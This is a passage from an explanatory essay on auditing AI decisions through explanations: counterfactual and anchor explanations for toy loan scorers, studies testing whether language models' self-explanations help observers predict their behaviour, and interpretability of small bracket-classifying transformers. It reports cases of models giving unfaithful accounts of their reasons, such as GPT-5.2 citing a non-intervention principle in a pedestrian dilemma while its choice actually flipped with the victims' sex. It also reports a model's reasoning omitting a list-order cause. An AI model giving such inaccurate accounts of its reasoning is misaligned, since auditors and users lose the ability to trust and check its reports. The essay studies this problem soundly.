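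That failure doesn't matter to Mira, because A and C would treat her the same way whatever she had written on her form, and she can contest either decision on the same grounds. If a company used C and told her "we subtract your debt from your income", it would be describing a slightly different procedure from the one it runs. This still seems to be the right explanation to give her, because a full account of C's steps would only hide how simple the rule is.

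It can matter a great deal to whoever maintains the scorer. Suppose the company decides to count household income instead of personal income, and an engineer changes C's second step but overlooks the first. Petra's partner earns 40, so her result is now 100 − (90 + 20) = −10, and C refuses her because of her partner's income. The same change to scorer A would have given 90 − 20 = 70. An auditor who approved C as "income minus debt" would have been right about the scorer she examined, but she could not have warned the company about this error.

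### One honest explanation

Testing altered forms one by one can take a long time when there are many entries to check. *XAudit*, by Yadav, Michal Moshkovitz and Kamalika Chaudhuri, works out how much an explanation can shorten the search. The auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a particular feature, such as the district. It is sensitive if at least one pair of inputs differs only in that feature and gets different outputs.

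She could try pairs at random. Suppose that at least 1 per cent of all possible pairs get different outputs, and she wants a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Since the chance of missing every time in n attempts is at most 0.99 to the power n, she needs about 300 pairs. This works for any kind of model and requires no explanations.

With the right explanation, she may need only one query. That explanation is a counterfactual, meaning the nearest input, by straight-line distance, that gets the other decision. The proof covers linear scorers, which multiply each entry by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. Scorer A is linear, with weights of 1 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for the district.

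We can plot Mira as a point on a map, with income increasing from west to east and debt from south to north. The border between refusal and approval is the diagonal line where income equals debt. The shortest way to a straight border is at right angles to it, and for a linear scorer the weights give that direction. Mira is 10 short of approval. Dividing this by the sum of the squared weights, 1 + 1 = 2, gives 5, so each entry moves by 5 times its weight. Her income rises from 30 to 35, her debt falls from 40 to 35, and her district stays the same. This moves her a distance of about 7, while raising her income alone to 40 would move her 10.

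The auditor now knows that income and debt both count and the district does not. A linear scorer uses the same weights for every applicant, so this holds for all of them, not just Mira. For scorer B, the counterfactual would have changed only the district. If the form records South as 0 and North as 1, and B approves anyone with at least 0.5, the nearest approved version of Mira has a district value of 0.5. No real district has that value, but the proof allows the auditor and the company to use any numbers.

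The result also depends on the auditor knowing in advance that the scorer is linear, on her and the company agreeing on the method of explanation, and on the company answering truthfully. If the scorer isn't linear, a counterfactual for Mira shows only which way the border lies near her.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the auditor should be careful about interpreting the size of a change, because it depends on the units. Suppose the form gives debt in hundreds of euros, so that Mira's debt is 400 instead of 40. The nearest approved input then has an income of about 39.9 and a debt of about 399. Almost the whole change is now in the income, although the scorer treats her exactly as before. The units do not affect whether an entry changes, which is all that Yadav and colleagues use, but a customer who received this second explanation might conclude that her debt hardly mattered.

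Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. An "anchor" describes a region around the input in which the decision stays the same. A useful anchor for Mira would be "anyone with an income of 30 or less and a debt of 40 or more". But a company could truthfully say instead that scorer A refuses everyone whose income and debt are the same multiple of Mira's, such as 60 and 80. The auditor could have worked that out from the refusal if she knew the threshold was 0. In the worst case, therefore, she learns nothing from anchors that she couldn't learn from the decisions. But in an experiment on census data, more typical anchors allowed an auditor to learn a linear scorer's weights with less than half as many queries.

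For a decision tree, the explanation is the list of checks that the tree applied to one applicant. In the worst case, the auditor has to explore the whole tree before she finds a check on, say, the applicant's sex. Yadav and colleagues tried this on credit-default data. With a tree of 1,030 nodes (branching points and end points), the auditor needed 54 queries on average to find the check, compared with 905 for random testing.

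This method is flawed because a tree can test an applicant's sex and then give the same answer on both branches. No two applicants who differ only in sex would then get different decisions, so by the definition above the tree is not sensitive to sex. The auditor would still report that it was, because she would see the test inside the tree and wrongly infer that the output depends on sex. The proof seems to work only if trees contain no such redundant tests.

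Yadav and colleagues also describe a general strategy. The auditor keeps a list of the models that fit the answers so far, chooses the query that would eliminate the most models in the worst case, and stops when the remaining models agree on the property she is checking. If her list contains only scorers A, B and C, and she wants to know whether the district matters, one query is enough. She submits Mira's form with the district changed to North. An approval leaves only B, while a refusal leaves A and C. Neither A nor C uses the district, so after a refusal she can stop without knowing which of the two the company has.

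She could not have learned this by making more queries. The strategy works only for properties that Yadav and colleagues call testable, which must be the same for any two models that give the same output for every input. Whether a scorer is sensitive to the district is testable in this sense, but whether it adds income and debt together is not.

### When the explanation is false

All this assumed that the company is honest. A dishonest company could answer every query with scorer A's decisions and explanations while using scorer B on real customers, and the auditor couldn't detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the company could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

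A company may also report its decisions truthfully but explain them falsely, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions and would catch a lie about them. She can check part of a counterfactual by submitting an application with the changed figures. If the company uses scorer B but claims that Mira needed an income of 35 and a debt of 35, the auditor enters these figures, leaves the district as South, and gets a refusal.

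A false explanation can still pass this check. Suppose the company uses a fourth scorer, which subtracts debt from income but adds 10 for anyone from the North. It again claims that the nearest approved input is an income of 35 and a debt of 35, with the district unchanged. This time the scorer does approve that input, but it isn't the nearest one. Changing only the district from 0 to 1 also raises Mira's score to 0, and it is a much smaller change. An auditor who trusted the explanation would wrongly conclude that the district had no weight.

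To catch this, she has to look for approved inputs closer to Mira than the one the company named. Yadav and colleagues propose sampling points at random within that distance and repeating the search around any closer one, though they admit this may not always work well. Checking anchors can take more work than it saves. The auditor needs about 18,000 samples, by the inequality they use, to confirm what share of an anchor's region gets the same decision to within 1 percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. The random search that needed no explanations took about 300 pairs. They conclude that when a company is likely to lie, the auditor does better to ignore the anchors and test pairs.

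The expert in Vienna had also worried about false explanations. He wanted CK to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check what the firm told her. But if a firm described scorer A and used scorer B, its list could look just like the table of four applicants, and every line would match the false description.

The Court of Justice did not give CK a right to such a list. If a firm says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court is then in roughly the position of Yadav and colleagues' trusted third party. But scorer B would still mislead officials who only compared the firm's description with its records. They would have to run the same scorer that the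 firm uses on real customers and change the district in the input.

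## Language models that explain their own answers

If a lender's scorer is a language model, a customer like CK could ask the model why it refused her. She would probably get a fluent reply that mentioned her income or her address, but it could be as false as a description from a dishonest company. CK can't compare the reply with the model's true reasons, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers therefore often check whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a different input, which is easier to test.

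Suppose a language model reads a description of a 55-year-old man with chest pain, answers that he has heart disease, and explains that his age and chest pain point to it. Researchers then change his age to 35 and leave the rest of the description alone. An observer who has seen the original description and answer, but not the explanation, predicts how the model will answer now. The observer then reads the explanation and predicts again. The researchers check both predictions by running the model on the altered description. The observer can be a person, but in most of the recent studies it is another language model, which can make thousands of predictions for little money.

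In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, tested language models' explanations of their own answers by having observers predict how a model would answer changed inputs. The observers made predictions only with the explanation, so those who scored well might have done just as well without it. Later studies added predictions made without the explanation for comparison, as Hase and Bansal had done for classifiers.

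### How to measure the gain

The simplest measure is the rise in the observer's accuracy. But an observer who is already right 90 per cent of the time can't improve by more than 10 points, however good the explanations are. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the rise by the largest rise that was possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) ÷ (1 − accuracy without explanation)

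Suppose an observer predicts a model's answers to 100 altered descriptions and gets 70 right without explanations and 80 right with them. Explanations cut her mistakes from 30 to 20, so the gain is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33. A rise in accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent would be smaller, but the gain would be 0.5 because her mistakes would halve. A gain of 1 means explanations made her predictions perfect, and a negative gain means they made them worse.

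The gain is a net figure, so the explanations might have corrected 10 of her predictions and made none worse, or corrected 18 and made 8 correct ones wrong. An auditor should want to know which happened, because in the second case 8 explanations led her to expect something the model didn't do.

### Studies in which explanations helped

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested 18 language models from five families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models answered yes-or-no questions in seven areas, such as whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave, and which pedestrians a vehicle should hit. The questions came in 7,000 pairs. In most areas, the researchers took both cases in a pair from real data and chose ones that differed in at most two details, so that the altered case would be realistic. Five language models served as observers.

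Explanations from all 18 models improved the observers' predictions. For GPT-5.2, average accuracy rose from 72.5 to about 82 per cent, a gain of 0.35. The smallest gain was 0.11, for a very small model, and the largest was 0.37. Beyond a modest size, larger models did not reliably give more useful explanations.

The gain varied widely around these averages. It was 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for the dilemmas about pedestrians, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the vehicle continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the vehicle swerve and kill the men, although anyone who believed its explanation would have predicted that it would let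 the vehicle continue.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in about 6 per cent of cases for the best models and 15 per cent for the worst. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they include cases the observers would have got wrong anyway. In the income questions, such explanations were more common when a person's education changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mostly had trouble putting their reasons into words and were not hiding a social bias. The pedestrian example shows that this assumption is not always safe.

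The evidence from human observers is much weaker. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The researchers altered each question in seven ways, for example by replacing "car" with "sports car" in a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted the answers of GPT-4, now an old model. When they saw the model's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

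The explanations made people more confident that they could predict the model but hardly any better at predicting it, which is the pattern Trout warned about. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time, but an auditor who reads a model's explanation after seeing its answer does that too.

Language models that took the same kind of test improved much more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. Part of this gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. The models first had to decide whether they could infer the new answer, and on one type of question the weaker model started at 40.5 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. On the questions that people also answered, the model observer's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time,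 compared with 50 per cent by chance. A large gain for model observers is therefore poor evidence that people would benefit.

The volunteers also wrote down how they reached their predictions. The model's explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. One volunteer read that certain programmes give free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred how the model would answer a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations contained a plausible detail that did not settle the new question, which could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

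### How much of the gain is about the model?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* shows how an explanation can help an observer without revealing anything particular to the model that wrote it. Three small models read a passage and answered a question about it, and the observer, GPT-5-mini, tried to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. The step-by-step reasoning a model wrote before answering raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points. A justification written after answering raised it by only 3 to 4.5 points.

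In one case, the altered question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the observer predicted that the model would answer 1890. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. But any careful reader would decline to name a date that the passage doesn't contain, so the observer had learned something about the passage that would have improved predictions about almost any competent model.

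The researchers tested this by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Llama 3's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama 3's own answers, and by an average of 18 points in predicting those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on which model produced the reasoning.

This may also be why studies disagree about step-by-step reasoning. Mayne and colleagues found it less useful than the shorter explanations that models write for users. In their test, a short description already contained everything relevant, so the reasoning could add few facts and was about five times as long. When readers have to search a passage for the relevant parts, reasoning that repeats those parts is bound to help.

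Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced the larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'.

One example shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 attributed its prediction mainly to her short time at the company, while Claude attributed its prediction to a combination of factors, including her low salary and junior position. The researchers then increased her education level and her time at the company. A reader of GPT-5.2's explanation would correctly expect it to now predict that she would stay, while a reader of Claude's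 would correctly expect it to still predict that she would leave. When the researchers swapped the explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, which outsiders can't get from the models' inputs and outputs. The advantage is probably real, but that conclusion is too strong. Each outside model had explained its own answer to the same question, not the other model's, and none had studied a record of that model's behaviour. Someone like Omar, who had altered hundreds of inputs and watched what happened, might well have written a better explanation than the model did.

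The advantage is small. In every family, other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths or more of the gain, so the observers benefited mostly from a sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

Even this may overstate how much the observers learned. Without explanations, they often predicted that an alteration would change the answer when it did not. One observer made this mistake in 35 per cent of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18 per cent. The observer could have learned from an explanation that the altered detail did not matter. But a confident defence of the original answer might also have made that answer seem less likely to change, regardless of the reasons given.

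There is some evidence against this second possibility, since explanations don't always push observers towards expecting no change. In the study of yes-or-no questions, explanations made model observers less likely to repeat the original answer, particularly when it had been wrong. For GPT-4's wrong answers, this tendency fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions that language models had altered, though usually by much less on the other questions. However, the tasks were very different. To settle the matter, an examiner could also record the score of an observer who always repeats the original answer.

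### Studies in which explanations did not help

The heart patients and employees were each described by a short list of details, any of which might matter. People use language models for much less orderly tasks. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in responses to real users' requests and tried to find out what had caused it.

The researchers had a model respond to each request 30 times, and a second model looked through the responses for anything unexpected. The second model then edited the request in 5 to 15 different ways, collected new responses, and recorded whether the unexpected behaviour became more or less common. In one example, Gemma 3 was explaining computer code with a function that picked random numbers. The function had two settings, "max" and "min", and with these at 10 and 2 it picked numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma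 misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the second model renamed the settings "a" and "b". The original names suggested an upper and a lower limit, although the code did not use them that way.

The researchers built a changed-input test from these experiments. An observer saw the request and the response and judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. To make the answers clear-cut, the researchers kept only edits that had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by no more than 15. The wrong options were hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought each one plausible enough to try.

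Two models, one small and one large, then explained their own behaviour, and five observers of different strengths took the test with and without the explanations. The explanations did not help the observers with either model. The researchers next trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, to teach them to name causes and the edits that would reveal them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest observers but made the strongest ones do worse.

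Karvonen and colleagues put this down to explanations that were confident and specific but often wrong. If such explanations point to the right prediction 70 times in 100, for example, following them helps an observer who would have got 60 right alone and hurts one who would have got 80. The strong observers would have lost nothing by ignoring the explanations, so their lower scores show that they were using them.

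This makes it hard to give each explanation a single score for usefulness. De Regt and Dieks already held that intelligibility depends on the scientist's skills, but they meant that skilled people can use theories that others can't. Here the more skilled observers were misled because they could use the explanations.

A model's step-by-step reasoning can leave out a cause of its answer. In another of the investigations, a user gave a model a list of 14 television shows and asked for a story about two of them. The model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who trusted the reasoning would have predicted no change, since moving the show did not make it any less popular.

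Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same experiments to predict how edits would affect Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted these effects as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they swapped the models' roles.

This seems to contradict Mayne and colleagues, but the outsiders in the two studies had different amounts of information. In Mayne's study, they had only the answer to one question, and their explanations were slightly less useful than the model's own. Llama was trained on nearly 24,000 examples of how Qwen responds to edits, and it did as well as Qwen itself. Both results would follow if a model's explanation contains a little information about its habits that outsiders can also get by experiment. However, other researchers trained the same two models on a narrower task and found an advantage for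 self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs.

### Observers who bypass the explanation

A small gain can mean that an explanation contains little useful information, or that the observer didn't need it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) investigated the second possibility. They studied classifiers that sort texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by whether they are favourable. Four fairly small language models acted as observers and had to predict the classifier's labels for new texts. The test was observational, and the explanations did not come from the classifiers themselves.

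In the simplest condition, an observer received a description of the task and the names of the labels, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's decisions. It still predicted more than 70 per cent of the labels correctly in several of the data sets.

A score of 70 per cent is more impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. An observer who always gave the true label would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70, an observer had to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes, which would add the other 20 points. A biography that misleads a classifier about someone's profession will often mislead a language model in the same way.

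Explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four observers, and the quality of the explanations seemed to make little difference. For a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the label "dentist" with terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another offered "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. Observers had the same average score with both. With film reviews, observers almost always gave the true label, whatever they had been told about the classifier, because they were labelling the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's label.

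An examiner can try to prevent this by renaming the labels "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, so that observers have to learn from the explanations what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues found that this creates another way to cheat. They invented an explanation that merely attached the original label to each class, such as "surgeon" to the class of surgeons. It beat all the genuine methods of the same type, although it contained nothing about how the classifier distinguishes a surgeon from a physician. Once the observers knew what the labels meant, they could go back to sorting the texts themselves.

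The experiment shows that observers can score well for reasons unconnected with the explanation, which matters as much for the predictive account as for the causal one. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the observers ignored the explanations, which helped most with labels that were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". Larger observers might behave differently.

De Regt and Dieks ask whether people can recognise the consequences of a theory. Suppose someone predicts that the pressure in a heated container will rise because she once saw an aerosol can explode in a fire. The kinetic theory has that consequence, but she didn't get it from the theory, which she may never have heard of, so her correct prediction doesn't show that the theory is intelligible to her. Similarly, if someone correctly predicts what an AI model will do without using an explanation of the model, the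 prediction doesn't show whether the explanation is intelligible.

The observer may nevertheless understand the model to some extent. If she can predict how a good medical model will respond to a wide range of altered patient descriptions because she is a good doctor, she knows much of what its answers depend on. But she can't credit the model's explanation for her predictions. Her medical knowledge will also lead her to predict wrongly where the model departs from good medicine, and an auditor needs to know about exactly those cases.

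Subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it removes what they could do alone, but doesn't show what caused the remaining gain. The observer may have learned what the model relies on, or picked up a fact about the passage or the meaning of a label. A gain of zero is also ambiguous, because the explanation may have been empty or the observer may have ignored an excellent one.

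Accuracy also depends on both whether an explanation is intelligible and whether it is true, which de Regt and Dieks's criterion keeps separate. In the dilemma about the pedestrians, a principle of not taking active measures clearly implies that the vehicle should continue ahead, whoever is in its way. A reader who predicts this has recognised a consequence of the explanation without calculation, so the explanation is intelligible to her, but her prediction is wrong because the explanation is false. Someone who couldn't follow the explanation might also have predicted wrongly. An examiner could test intelligibility and truth separately by first asking observers what the model should do if the explanation is true, then comparing their answers with what the model does.

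### When the test measures causal grasp

When researchers change an input and run the model again, they learn something about what its output depends on, but not whether an observer has learned it from the model's explanation. The best evidence for that comes from cases where ordinary knowledge of the task suggests one answer and the explanation suggests another.

A language model that scores job applications might explain that it gives no weight to the applicant's college. Most observers would expect a famous college to help. If an observer reads the explanation and correctly predicts that replacing an obscure college with a famous one won't change the score, she has probably used the explanation. If the model had instead said that it valued long experience, she might have guessed without the explanation that ten more years would raise the score. Poché and colleagues recommend including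 more of the model's errors for much the same reason, since an observer can't predict them from the right answers alone.

The kind of alteration also matters. A model may respond to a combination of factors, so Mayne and colleagues let two details change at once to test whether explanations cover such combinations. That is reasonable, but a correct prediction then doesn't show which detail the observer thought was important. To find out whether an explanation is right about the effect of an applicant's sex, an auditor has to change only the sex. In the study that used passages, the researchers replaced the whole question. That is closer to an observational test, because the observer mainly has to predict how well the model will read.

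Even a good result on single changes concerns only inputs and outputs. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. As scorer C showed, such an explanation can still misdescribe the steps inside the model.

### Can both sets of results stand?

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different, and this is plausible. A description of a patient contains perhaps eight details, and a model that mentions the two or three that most influenced its answer has covered many of the changes that researchers might make. But a user's request can contain a page of code, and the cause of an error may be something that nobody would think to mention, such as the names of two settings.

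The researchers also chose their cases differently. Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary cases, in which the models had often relied on the sort of reasons a sensible person would give. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so sensible reasons were less likely to be the true ones. The two results are compatible, because models' explanations can help with ordinary decisions and fail with strange ones.

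The strength of the observer also matters. In Mayne and colleagues' study, accuracy rose by nearly 12 percentage points for the weakest observer and by about 5 for the strongest. The strongest had fewer mistakes to correct, but it also removed a smaller share of them, about 23 per cent compared with 34 per cent for the weakest. An even stronger observer facing harder cases might gain nothing, as Karvonen and colleagues found.

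The positive results are therefore good evidence that explanations contain some information about how models treat routine cases. They give an auditor less reason to trust explanations when she is looking for faults, because a fault is more like the misread code than a typical heart patient. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that anyone who can send inputs to a model can make an edit and see its effect instead of predicting it. An explanation is then most useful for suggesting what to change, but the explanation from the model that kept choosing *Phineas and Ferb* gave no reason to try reordering the list.

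## Small networks predicted from parts that may not cause their behaviour

An auditor who cannot rely on a model's own account of its reasons can look inside the model for parts that predict what it will do in situations she hasn't tried. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts in hundreds of small networks. They found some that predicted the networks' behaviour well, although disabling them sometimes made that behaviour stronger.

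### Two rules that fit the same examples

The networks learned to accept or reject strings of up to 40 opening and closing brackets. Two rules fit all the training examples, because every string the networks were trained to accept satisfied both rules and every string they were trained to reject broke both. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, as in ordinary writing.

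Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings of an unfamiliar kind, which satisfy the counting rule but break the nesting rule. The table gives some examples. Some networks turned out to use a cruder rule, shown in the last column, of accepting any string that starts with an opening bracket.

| String | Kind | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
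| `(()())` | familiar | accept | accept | accept |
| `())(((` | familiar | reject | reject | accept |
| `())(()` | unfamiliar | accept | reject | accept |
| `)(()()` | unfamiliar | accept | reject | reject |

The networks were transformers, like most language models, but had at most about 153,000 parameters. They had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads in each. Li and colleagues also used three strengths of weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero as it learns. They trained 15 networks for each combination of settings, varying only the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. All 270 networks classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly.

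The networks disagreed widely on the 1,000 unfamiliar strings. Sixty-six accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these networks had a single layer. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent, as the nesting rule requires, but only three rejected them all. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, followed the first-bracket rule. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have made them accept about half of those they had to reject. Li and colleagues think the rule was left over from an early stage of training. Random differences in the starting parameters or the order of the examples could alone change a network's rejection rate on the unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points.

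So an auditor could not have used an observational test on familiar strings to find out which rule a network followed, just as the file of four loan applicants was not enough to tell scorer A from scorer B.

### A sign of the nesting rule

A head's attention is the weight it gives to each position in the string. Li and colleagues examined the attention at the end of the string, where the network outputs its answer.

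They compared it with the depth of each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. In `())(((`, the depths are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The third bracket closes something that was never open, so the depth falls below zero, which can't happen in a properly nested string. Some heads gave all the positions with negative depth more attention than any other position, or gave them all less. Li and colleagues called a head hierarchical if it did this for at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of position. They could find these heads using only familiar strings.

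None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head. Among the other 180 networks, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, but only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected most of the strings had such a head. A hierarchical head was therefore a strong sign of the nesting rule, but its absence was much weaker evidence against the rule.

Li and colleagues used a ranking score to compare looking inside a network with knowing how it was trained, because these percentages don't show which is better. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the hierarchical heads scored 0.85 on networks set aside for testing. A predictor that used only the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay scored 0.95, so an observer with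 this information could have done better without looking inside.

The researchers then set aside all the networks with a particular number of layers and strength of weight decay, and tried to rank them. The score for the training settings fell to 0.54, which was almost inevitable because networks can't be ranked by settings they share. The score for the heads was still 0.73. This is more impressive than it looks, because the remaining differences between the networks were mostly due to chance.

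Li and colleagues repeated the work on 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. One statement was "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." A network that follows the grammar moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A network that moves the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training examples, the main verb's auxiliary always came first, so both rules gave the same result.

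Here the sign was an attention head in one of the first three layers that attended strongly to the main auxiliary. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 per cent mostly followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences. These made up 85 per cent of all the networks that mostly followed it, which implies that about 8 of the 20 networks without the head (40 per cent) did so too. The head was therefore useful evidence, but an auditor who relied on it alone would have been wrong about roughly one network in four.

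### Taking the patterns away

Li and colleagues tested whether the networks relied on these patterns by using ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes. They made every head spread its attention equally over all the positions available to it, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

The result depended on the type of hierarchical head. One type always attended most to positions with negative depth. Networks with heads that did this on unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule less closely after ablation, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it. The other type, called sign-matching, attended to negative positions if the string ended at a negative depth, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule more closely after ablation, so the heads worked against the rule even though their presence was a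 sign that a network followed it.

The unfamiliar strings may explain part of this. They all have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they end at depth zero. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the positions where no error has occurred. Li and colleagues suggest that such heads either develop as a side effect of learning the nesting rule or malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

Disabling all the heads at once could have mixed up the effects of different heads, but the researchers found the same pattern, though usually weaker, when they disabled heads one at a time. A more serious problem is that they sorted the heads by their behaviour on unfamiliar strings, whereas the prediction used heads identified on familiar ones. Heads can change type between the two, and a quarter of those that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to negative positions on unfamiliar ones.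 When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling them tended to weaken the nesting rule whichever type a network had. Many of the heads behind the successful predictions may therefore have helped to cause the behaviour they predicted.

In the networks that formed questions, disabling the heads changed the average result by less than one percentage point. These heads seem to have predicted the behaviour without causing it, unless other parts of the network compensated. Li and colleagues accept that such signs do not generally work against the behaviour they predict, and describe the bracket networks as proof that they can.

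Suppose Ruth finds a sign-matching head in one of the bracket networks and concludes that the network follows the nesting rule. She can predict that it will reject `())(()` but accept `()()()`, which is the same string with the third and fourth brackets swapped. A network that counts would accept both. If she is right about the rule, she will pass an observational test on unfamiliar strings and a changed-input test. She therefore grasps how the string causally affects the verdict, even if the head that gave her the clue plays no part in producing it.

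She would probably fail an internal-intervention test. She would naturally expect the network to follow the nesting rule less closely if someone evened out its attention, but in many cases it would follow the rule more closely.

### The case for relying on correlations

Li and colleagues think this failure matters little. In their view, researchers can show that they understand a network either by controlling it or by simulating it, which includes predicting its response to new inputs. They argue that the traces a rule leaves inside a network can be valuable whether or not the network uses them. *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the bracket networks, challenged the idea that only interventions can be a basis for explaining what a model does.

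Li and colleagues also found that causal tests can mislead. Evening out the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only half a percentage point on average, but it had large effects on unfamiliar ones. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. A researcher who ran this test on familiar strings alone might have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that networks contain backup parts that can replace a disabled part on familiar strings but are unreliable on unfamiliar ones.

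This is a good reason to run causal tests on unusual inputs as well, not to run fewer tests. An ablation on unfamiliar strings showed how much attention mattered for those strings. On Woodward's account, the ablation on familiar strings shows what happens with familiar strings, but doesn't settle how far that result extends.

Li and colleagues compare their approach to twin studies. Geneticists learn a lot from comparing identical twins with fraternal ones, while editing a single gene can be less informative because it may disrupt unrelated processes. Disabling a head could cause similar disruption. But twin studies are valuable largely because they help to separate causes. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, so if identical twins are more alike, shared upbringing is a less likely explanation. The nearest equivalent in the bracket study is the comparison of networks with the same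 number of layers and the same weight decay. This comparison rules out those two settings as the reason the heads are associated with the rule, so it already answers part of a causal question.

Li and colleagues also draw on the dispute between realism and instrumentalism in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that successful theories describe things that exist, such as quarks. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, and that a quark may be only a convenient variable for doing so. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They treat the hierarchical pattern as part of their scientific model, without insisting that it is a real mechanism inside the networks.

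De Regt could agree with much of this, since he thinks an intelligible theory need not be true. But an instrumentalist has no reason to care only about predictions for new inputs. The effect of disabling a head is just as observable as the network's response to an unfamiliar string, and someone who took the sign-matching heads for the mechanism would predict that effect wrongly. The analogy with quarks is also imperfect, because researchers can set a head's attention to any value and observe the result. Li and colleagues have a stronger practical argument, that a complete causal analysis is difficult even for networks this small.

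### The barometer

People who favour the causal view usually reply that two things can go together because they share a cause. A falling barometer and a storm both come from low air pressure, so holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. The barometer's reading also falls if you carry it up a hill, even in fine weather.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out that, in research on the internals of language models generally, a pattern that accompanies a behaviour may cause it, or something earlier in the model may cause both. Researchers can tell which by intervening in the model, but not by observation alone. The paper also reviews 186 claims from 50 papers and judges that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported, although it blames the field's unsettled vocabulary more than its findings.

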